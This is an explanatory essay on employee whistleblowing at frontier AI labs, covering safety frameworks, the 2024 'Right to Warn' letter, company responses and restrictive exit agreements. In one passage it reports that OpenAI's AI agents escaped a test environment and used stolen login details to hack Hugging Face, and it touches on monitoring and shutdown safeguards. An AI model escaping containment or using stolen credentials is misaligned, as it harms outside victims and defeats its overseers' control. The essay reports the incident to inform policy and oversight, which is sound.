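# The Right to Warn: Employee Whistleblowing as a Condition on Frontier AI Labs

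## Who knows what inside a frontier AI lab, and the ways they can tell others

A right to warn is an employee's freedom to tell their company's board, regulators, independent experts or the public about the risks of the company's AI technology without being punished for it. The phrase comes from *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published in June 2024. Eleven of them were from OpenAI.

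Frontier AI companies promise to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to hold back models that turn out to be too dangerous, and to guard their models against theft. For the most part, only their own staff can see whether they keep these promises. If a company quietly broke one, who would know, and whom could they tell?

### What a frontier lab promises

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Which models count as frontier changes over time. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

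Lawmakers need a stable way to decide which developers a law covers, so they use the amount of computation that goes into training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It puts stricter duties on "large" developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Both figures come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

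A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The rating is "Critical" if the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For these models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*.

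Such frameworks began as voluntary documents. The first appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and sixteen companies agreed to publish one in connection with a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Labs also revise them often. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026 and another after that. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own in August 2026. Anyone who suspects that a lab has broken its policy therefore has to find out which version was in force at the time.

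SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Kodama and Chen give the penalty as up to $1 million per violation, but enforcement still depends on someone noticing the violation.

### What only insiders can see

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's practices comes from the lab's own disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored fourteen developers on how much they reveal. The average was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about the measures against them. Those scores rest on reports that the developers themselves submitted, and they predate SB 53, so they are at best a rough guide to the present. Disclosure was weaker still in some areas. According to the report, it is unclear whether leading developers use practices such as access controls and insider threat detection to secure their model weights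 (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief would want).

Test results are partly visible to the public. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, but the company chooses which findings to write up. Readers cannot tell from the report how long a test ran, whether the testers had a version of the model with its refusals switched off, or whether someone dropped a planned test. The people who were due to run a dropped test will know that it was skipped.

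Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to see than released ones because customers don't use them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident had a victim outside the company, unlike one in which a model misbehaves entirely within the lab's own network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) draws attention to the risks of developing and testing models internally. California gets a partial view of these risks because large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary, which they write themselves, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

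*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. For a company short of chips, that is a large share and a tempting one to cut later. In November 2026 OpenAI described safeguards for each stage from training to public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, training now runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. These claims are precise, but outsiders have no way to check the 35-second figure.

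Outsiders can struggle to answer even a simple question about a lab's staffing. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper and the company may have meant different things by "disbanded". Anyone who had worked on the team would know who was still doing the work.

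People inside a lab also differ in what they know. At OpenAI, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Each depends on what the people below report.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier lab has promised in its framework to spend twenty working days before any major release testing whether the new model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. (The EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access.) An engineer who maintains the testing systems sees in the job logs that the runs stopped on day six, shortly after the lab moved the launch date up. The lab then publishes a report stating that it completed its pre-release evaluation. The engineer knows that the testing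 was cut short, but the public, the regulator and quite possibly the board do not.

She may also be missing something. Perhaps the results were already so clear by day six that more runs would have added nothing, or another team finished the job on different machines. An insider knows more than outsiders but not everything, which affects how she should raise the matter and with whom.

### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

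Whistleblowing here means an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (Bok, 1980) compares it to sounding an alarm from within. Scholars disagree over whether the disclosure must leave the organisation. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) sets out Peter Jubb's strict definition, which requires a person with privileged access to deliberately disclose concealed wrongdoing in an organisation to an outside body that could remedy it, with the result that the information becomes public. Under that definition, the engineer is not a whistleblower if she takes her logs to the board. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) also counts reports made inside the organisation, while Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* gives them a separate name. The wider definition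 suits AI labs better, because a board may well be best placed to stop a release.

The word "danger" in the definition is also necessary. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be risky but break no law. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap for large developers, but a definition limited to illegal conduct would still leave out many things an engineer might reasonably worry about.

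If she argues in a team meeting that six days of testing is too short, that is ordinary internal dissent, because everyone in the room already knows the facts and they disagree about what to do. If a board committee believes the full test took place and she tells it that testing lasted six days, she has disclosed something, and on the wider definition she has blown the whistle. In practice the line is blurry, since she may not know what her manager's manager has heard.

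Leaking is harder to separate from whistleblowing. Suppose the engineer sends a reporter the launch date and the benchmark scores because the reporter is a friend. Few people would call this whistleblowing. Veeneman's *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing* reports how the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers, distinguishes the two. A leaker is an anonymous source who releases unauthorised and often sensitive information about an organisation's inner workings, whereas a whistleblower releases information that shows serious wrongdoing, mismanagement, waste or some other abuse of public trust. The distinction depends mainly on what is released and very little on whether the source is anonymous. Veeneman's leading example of a whistleblower is Mark Felt, the FBI official who fed the Washington Post its Watergate story under the name Deep Throat. Much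 of the quarrel over disclosures from labs is about which word to use. If the engineer passed the job logs to the same reporter, her employer would probably call it a leak and she would call it a warning, and both could be accurate.

She could instead resign in protest. If she says only that she has lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, outsiders learn that somebody was unhappy, which has some value, but they do not learn what happened on day six. If she also discloses that, she becomes a whistleblower. She can still qualify after leaving, since even Jubb's strict definition covers people who used to have access.

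An outside audit differs from all of these because the auditor is not an employee and has the company's consent. Signatories of the EU's code commit to using independent evaluators for most new frontier models. METR wrote its report on the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to investigate. Auditors are independent and do not risk a career inside the company, but they depend on what the lab shows them. An auditor who receives a tidy summary of the cyberattack test has no particular reason to ask for the job logs unless an engineer suggests it. This is the basis for the argument that insiders who are free to speak can make it possible to check a lab's other promises.

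### Three audiences

Boot sorts reports by whether they go to the organisation itself, the proper supervisory authorities, or the public through the media. In an AI lab, internal reports can go to anyone from a line manager up to the board. These people can delay a release the same day and read the full logs without anyone breaching confidentiality, but they may also be responsible for the decision being reported, such as moving the launch date. Even so, more than 95 percent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, according to the project that published Veeneman's article.

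Governments are the next most distant audience for a warning. Under SB 53, the engineer would most naturally report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. In Europe, the AI Office runs an online tool for such reports. Officials can demand documents and impose fines, though perhaps not before the launch.

The public is the widest audience, and Boot thinks telling it raises the most ethical questions. One reason, in the engineer's case, is that her logs contain the attack scenarios the lab was testing, which might help someone mount an attack. She could tell a newspaper only that the lab cut a twenty-day test to six days, but she would then be asking readers to take her word against a published report.

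### What an employee stands to lose

Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning that unless a contract provides otherwise, either side may end it at any time, without notice or a stated reason, so long as the real reason is not illegal. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, has described how quickly this can happen. He says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that he was told the reason, the way he had communicated with METR, only verbally (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed the researchers for violating its policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). Most states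 don't require employers to put their reasons in writing, so outsiders have little to check the two accounts against.

Speaking up can cost an employee a lot of money, because equity (shares, or units that behave like shares) makes up a large part of pay at these companies. Employees earn their equity gradually, or "vest" it, commonly over four years in the technology industry. Suppose the engineer has a salary of $300,000 and joined with a $1.2 million grant that vests evenly over four years, so that half her yearly pay is equity. After two and a half years, she has vested $750,000 and has $450,000 left to vest. If the lab dismisses her the day after she speaks up, she would ordinarily lose the unvested $450,000. She would keep the $750,000, but if the lab is a private company, she can't simply sell her equity on a stock exchange and may need the lab's cooperation to turn it into cash. Her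 warning could also lower the value of everything she holds.

A right to warn would have to reduce these burdens, and some of its advocates want to make it a condition on labs. They would consider a lab's frontier development justified or legitimate only while the lab grants that right. They would object to a lab that refused it even if every model the lab had released so far had proved harmless.

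## What the 2024 Right to Warn letter asks of AI companies

The letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is still the best-known statement of what such a right should contain. Its signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles. They published it a few weeks after news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned.

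Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at one of the two labs and eight had left. Six signed anonymously, including all four of the current OpenAI employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who helped organise the letter, told the New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald republished, that they feared retaliation. The only current employee of either lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. *OpenAI #8*, by the AI blogger thezvi, reproduces a post in which Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either employer and had signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

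Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Russell told The Drum that it was "quite brave and effective" (*AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up*, 2024). None of the three worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind by then, so their endorsement supports the letter's general argument but not any specific allegation. The thirteen signatories were a very small share of the two labs' staff.

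### The argument behind the principles

The signatories cite risks that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged, ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They say the companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories didn't trust every company to volunteer it, because effective oversight could cost the companies money.

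The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could solve the problem. They did not name a company there, but OpenAI was the obvious case. A nonprofit's board controlled the company and fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. He returned within days, and most of the old board left.

The signatories argue that until governments oversee the labs effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the company, which may itself be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

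Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee who signed, gave a more practical version, which thezvi also reproduced. Hilton thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was well drafted. He worried that the teams carrying it out might not get enough time to do it properly, and that an employee who noticed a broken commitment would have nobody to tell except the company that broke it. The engineer who saw the twenty-day cyberattack test stop on day six is in this position.

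The claim about the law was largely right, though lawyers disagreed on some details. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that California's whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs, covered only reports of law-breaking. They imagine a lab whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The lab adds flimsy safeguards, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it very uncertain whether the lab has broken any law, and so doubtful that an employee it fired for telling a government agency would have any legal remedy.

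One lawyer quoted by TechTarget thought that an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe should fall under the "public policy" exception, which lets some workers sue when their dismissal offends an important public interest. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told the same outlet that such an employee would have little protection at the federal level unless the complaint also fitted an existing statute, such as the one on securities fraud.

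Part of the 2024 argument is now out of date, because a large developer that secretly drops a promised test may well be breaking SB 53. The signatories base their argument on the lack of effective oversight, so the argument as written would lose some of its force if oversight became effective. Insiders would probably still be needed, though. Bullock and Arnold note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices a heavily regulated industry, has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

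### Criticism without a financial penalty

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids risk-related criticism of it. It also would not punish such criticism by interfering with the critic's vested economic benefits.

William Saunders, a signatory who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, comments on each principle in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He takes the first to cover public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. The engineer could therefore say in public that her lab's twenty-day test is too short, or that its published report doesn't state how long the testers actually worked. She could not mention day six, because she knows about it only from confidential logs.

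The first principle also protects only the $750,000 that the engineer has already vested. It does not mention the $450,000 she has yet to vest, and it does not by itself forbid the lab to dismiss her. However, "hindering" a vested benefit is a broad phrase. Saunders complained that OpenAI had not said whether it might bar critics from ever selling their equity. If the lab never let the engineer sell her shares, it would surely be hindering a benefit, even if it cancelled nothing.

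The signatories never define "risk-related", which appears in all four principles. Saunders takes it to mean an "argument that a system is causing now or could cause harm in the future". That covers complaints about biased hiring software as well as about extinction. It excludes personal grievances, and one of his examples of misuse is an employee called Eve who uses a company's openness about safety to attack her manager. The engineer's concern would qualify if she argued that the model might be dangerous because nobody had finished checking it, but not if she only complained that her department had missed a deadline.

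OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* shows that a company can write a usable definition. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, and lists inadequate mitigations as an example. The good-faith requirement is a useful addition, because the letter contains no standard for how honest or well-founded a concern must be.

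### An anonymous route that leads outside the company

The second principle would require a company to help set up a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff can raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. An internal hotline would not be enough, because it would reach the board at most.

Saunders illustrates this with an invented company, AICorp, where an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers. He contrasts this system with a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing. The letter does not require that everyone receive the report at once.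 Saunders's version is stronger for including this requirement, because a director who knows that an outsider has the same report has less reason to keep it quiet.

"Verifiably" is the hardest word in the letter to pin down. Presumably employees should be able to confirm for themselves that nobody can trace a report. A lab might let staff send reports from their own devices, through software that outside experts have inspected. But this would not help the engineer much if only four people at the lab ever read the job logs, because her manager could guess from the contents who wrote the report. She could make the details vaguer to protect herself, but then the board would have less to check.

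The process would also need to let directors send questions back to an anonymous employee. Another team may have finished her test on different machines, and a director can't easily find out whether she knows that without asking her. The signatories leave this open too.

The letter doesn't say who picks the independent organisation either. Saunders wants an organisation that has no incentive from the company to play down problems and that accepts a duty to keep the company's secrets. Ideally, it would be credible enough to announce that it had received several confidential concerns and believed the lab was behaving irresponsibly on a given issue. This would help the engineer, because the organisation could read the logs, ask the lab what happened after day six, and warn the public without publishing the attack scenarios. The arrangement would be much weaker if the lab chose and paid for the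 organisation, which the letter doesn't rule out.

### Open criticism, with trade secrets protected

Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let its staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as the board, regulators and the independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are properly protected.

How much the third principle permits depends on the difference between trade secrets and confidential information. Saunders treats any non-public information about a company as confidential. Trade secrets are the part of that information that describes how the company's internal systems work and that a rival could use to copy them. On his reading, the third principle lets staff reveal other confidential information, as long as it bears on a concern. For example, if managers say in meetings that they don't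 care whether their system treats people fairly, an employee could repeat that outside the company, because it wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

Disclosing that someone stopped the test on day six easily meets this condition, because a rival would learn nothing from it about how to build a model. The launch date is more doubtful. It isn't technical, but the lab's lawyers would argue that competitors want to know it, and the signatories don't explain what "appropriately protected" means or who decides.

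A "culture" is also hard to verify. Saunders gives the example of a company that invites staff to post about its safety work every month, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimands those who post anything negative. Outsiders would see cheerful posts and might take them as a sign of openness. Only the reprimanded employees could correct that impression.

### Going public after other routes fail

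Under the fourth principle, which has caused the most argument, a company would promise not to retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories concede that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go straight to the public.

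That last condition gives a company a reason to build the process, because a channel that staff trust can greatly reduce the risk of its secrets appearing in a newspaper. Under the letter's terms, a purely internal hotline isn't adequate, because concerns must also be able to reach regulators and an independent organisation. But nobody has the job of ruling on adequacy. A lab will tend to think its hotline is good enough, while an employee with frightening logs may disagree, and she may lose her job if she acts on her view.

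"Failed" is vague in the same way. In Saunders's good example, AICorp's policy allows thirty days for a reply to a concern. Eve hears nothing in that time and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. The example covers silence, but not a lab that replies on day twenty-nine that it has looked into the matter and is satisfied. The engineer might reasonably call that a failure if the reply didn't mention the missing fourteen days of testing, or she might accept it if it came with the other team's results. The letter also contains no exception for emergencies. Her lab cut the test short because it had moved the launch forward, and if the release is ten days away, customers would have the model before a thirty-day wait ended.

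The third and fourth principles partly conflict. On Saunders's reading of the third, she could tell the public about day six at once, because it is confidential but not a trade secret. Under the fourth, she should first go through an adequate process if one exists. The sensible way to combine them is to require the internal step for anything confidential and allow immediate public criticism only when nothing confidential is involved, but that makes the third principle narrower than Saunders thinks it is. He accepts that these are "principles, not laws" and that any company adopting them would have to work out the details.

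### The companies' replies

OpenAI answered the same day. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (Android Authority, 2024) gives the fullest version of the reply, which also mentioned a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. OpenAI said it had released all former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and dropped such clauses from its exit paperwork. But it insisted that open discussion must not endanger the security of its technology, and worried about disclosures to "bad actors" who could misuse that technology and damage America's lead in AI.

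This gave the signatories much of the first principle and something like the internal part of the second. OpenAI offered no route to regulators or an independent organisation, and made no promise about staff who go public after other routes fail. Saunders told TIME that Altman wanted a seat on every group that might oversee him, including the board and the committee, and that nobody in them could refuse him.

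A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also reported that DeepMind had not immediately responded.

### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the sharpest criticism of the letter on X. He accepted that some whistleblower protections are necessary, but thought that leaking confidential information from a frontier lab could be "outright dangerous" and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they thought they should. He said lab leaders had long let staff worry aloud about AI risk on the understanding that they kept confidences. If safety researchers threatened to break that understanding, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. He would have preferred a narrower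 request covering discussions of risk that contain no confidential material.

"Carte blanche" overstates what the letter requests. It limits protected public disclosures to risk-related ones and asks staff to reveal no more than they need to. Where an adequate process exists, they must try it first. Achiam's alternative, a right limited to public information, would leave the engineer with nothing to say, because the one fact that matters, that the test ended on day six, is confidential.

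He has a stronger case about judgement. Under the letter, the employee decides whether a concern is serious enough, whether the process has failed and which details are necessary, and she can be wrong about any of these. The letter protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but some information is dangerous without being commercially valuable, such as the attack scenarios in the engineer's logs. The letter's only safeguard against publishing those scenarios is its request not to release confidential information "unnecessarily". A better version of the fourth principle would bar the public release of information that could help someone cause serious harm, but let staff show it to a regulator.

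The evidence on whether the letter would damage trust inside labs is anecdotal on both sides. Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied to Achiam that colleagues regularly brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its safety policy. Her experience shows that people will invite a colleague who might object in the room, but it doesn't address Achiam's worry about colleagues who might later talk to a newspaper.

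The blogger thezvi took a middle position. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, although he was pessimistic about getting the third. He thought the fourth went too far, because no promise not to retaliate would be credible and the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He distinguished between firing people who go public, taking their equity and suing them. He thought it was highly reasonable, at a minimum, to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. Beyond that, he thought a person who believes the danger is grave enough should break the rules and accept the consequences. Those consequences include losses like the engineer's $450,000, so this approach would leave the public dependent on people who are willing to accept them.

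The bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, sets a similar limit. Bullock and Arnold explain that the bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if no one has broken the law. It would cover reports made inside the company or to government officials, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible because a law that is too broad might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

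Other critics complained that the signatories had revealed too little. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found it baffling that they wrote about a piece of paper they had signed instead of the dangers themselves (Hammond, in *The Open Letter*). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that Microsoft had tested a new OpenAI model in Bing without proper approval, which Microsoft denied. It suggested that confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from saying more. That is plausible, but someone with nothing to reveal would claim the same thing.

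Saunders (2024) was more specific that September, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. He stated in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He asked the senators for a clear point of contact and legal protection so that other insiders could report such problems too.

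### What labs have adopted since

No frontier lab appears to have committed to all four principles. OpenAI has publicly gone furthest on the first. In October 2024 it also became the first frontier company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for such policies. Publication matters for the second principle because outsiders can't judge whether a process is anonymous or adequate without reading the rules. When Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collected answers from labs that November, OpenAI linked to its policy, while others replied that theirs was private or declined to answer. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign for publication.

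The fourth principle remains the furthest from adoption, and OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 raise doubts about the third as well. OpenAI and Tomek Korbak disagree about why it dismissed him, but his account centres on his communication with METR, an outside organisation with relevant expertise and therefore the kind of recipient the signatories had in mind. The third principle would have protected him if he was raising a risk-related concern and gave away no trade secrets, but the public accounts don't contain enough detail to tell whether he met those conditions.

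## Contracts that forbid criticism or disclosure

Lab employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some sign further agreements when they leave. A confidentiality clause forbids them to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. A secrecy clause forbids them to reveal the agreement's terms or existence.

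A confidentiality clause alone would keep the engineer from mentioning day six, but a non-disparagement clause would also stop her from using public facts to argue that her lab's tests are too short. If she had also agreed to keep these clauses secret, she couldn't explain her silence, and people might assume she had no complaints.

Outsiders draw conclusions from former employees' silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, listed former OpenAI staff who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, including senior people at the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States. Several others on the original list then reported that they had never signed one, which outsiders could not have known from their silence.

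### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. The agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed, according to a passage of the Vox report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

In documents from one 2024 resignation, OpenAI (2024) told the departing employee that anyone with vested equity units had to sign a release of claims within sixty days to keep those units. The release lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days, so the sixty-day limit was of little use unless the company sent a new copy.

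A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but this one also restricted what the employee could say. The employee promised not to make any "disparaging" or "derogatory" statement reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no exception for true statements and no end date. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and would be liable if any of them disclosed the terms. An employee who broke these promises would owe OpenAI damages and its legal fees, and could also lose the equity.

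In return for signing the release, employees kept the units they had already earned. An employee's lawyer could object that this was no bargain, because a contract ordinarily requires each side to give something new. OpenAI could answer this objection because its grant agreements had made vested units conditional on a release from the start. But someone who agrees to sign a release of claims would hardly expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

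Vox also reported how the company handled people who hesitated to sign. When one asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers, occasional events where staff of a private company can sell their equity.

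Most people apparently signed. According to the LessWrong post, over 500 may have done so, going back to at least 2017, although OpenAI linked the agreement to equity only from 2019. Kokotajlo refused when he resigned in 2024, risking equity worth about $2 million, according to TIME, and by his own estimate at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Refusing kept him free to give his opinion, but he still couldn't reveal what he had seen inside the company, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining stayed in force.

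### OpenAI's apology and the signatures

Sam Altman apologised on X the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the company had never clawed any back, and that he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

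Vox's next report made the apology harder to accept. Its main finding, according to Business Insider, was that Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the companies through which staff held their equity. Vox found clauses in them that let OpenAI cancel vested units and decide who could join a share sale. The front page of one document of that date, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), puts the company's duty to its mission above any obligation to make a profit.

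Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign a long document without taking in every clause. It is much harder to believe that nobody senior knew. The names of Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president for people, are on the separation letter that states the sixty-day condition. Fortune (2025) later reported a court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The declaration is evidence of what some insiders believed, but it doesn't establish what Altman knew.

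Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI began releasing most former employees from these clauses and promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not someone had signed. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. If OpenAI kept its promise about vested units, Kokotajlo lost none of his, though he couldn't have known this when he refused to sign. A spokesperson quoted by NBC Los Angeles said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then.

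The release emails caused further confusion because OpenAI told some recipients that it did "not intend to enforce" any part of the agreement, but released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One former employee, whose account appears under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, realised that the secrecy clause still applied. This person could now criticise OpenAI but had to ask the company for permission to mention having once promised not to. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release. Another former employee pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only by a document that both sides signed, which an email from the company was not. OpenAI would probably have struggled to enforce a promise it had disowned in writing, but a cautious person might have wanted more certainty.

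### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to its chair on 1 July, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, and the letter became public on 13 July. It relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarizes as prohibiting companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations. The rule expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and a company can break it through the wording of a contract alone, even if it never sues anyone.

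*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleges four faults in OpenAI's agreements. The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Staff also had to keep quiet about agreements that were themselves unlawful and give up the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers. The press release calls the agreements illegal, but according to Whistleblower Network News, the firm's own fact sheet described only a potential violation.

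The 2024 exit papers support some of these charges better than others. The release included a sentence stating that nothing in it prevented the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the claim about non-disparagement. However, that sentence appears in a paragraph about lawsuits. A separate paragraph on proprietary information requires the chief operating officer's written consent for any disclosure and makes no exception for agencies. The release also left in place the confidentiality agreement from the employee's first day, so an exception limited to the release wouldn't necessarily have applied to that agreement.

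The charge about awards is stronger. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and the release made employees give up any "monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. OpenAI could reply that this didn't cover SEC awards, which come from a government fund. But in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let staff talk to agencies but made them waive awards. Neither OpenAI's private status nor its exception for agencies would therefore have been a defence.

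However, Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would help the engineer if her lab had misled investors about the cyberattack test, but not if it had misled only the public.

The SEC investigates in private, but the complaint had a visible effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August and asked for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The following year he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still pending and would stop companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates.

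### Anthropic's severance agreements and a case at Meta

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. After a LessWrong post alleged this in 2024, cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had started removing them on 1 June, would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns, and had never tied them to vested equity.

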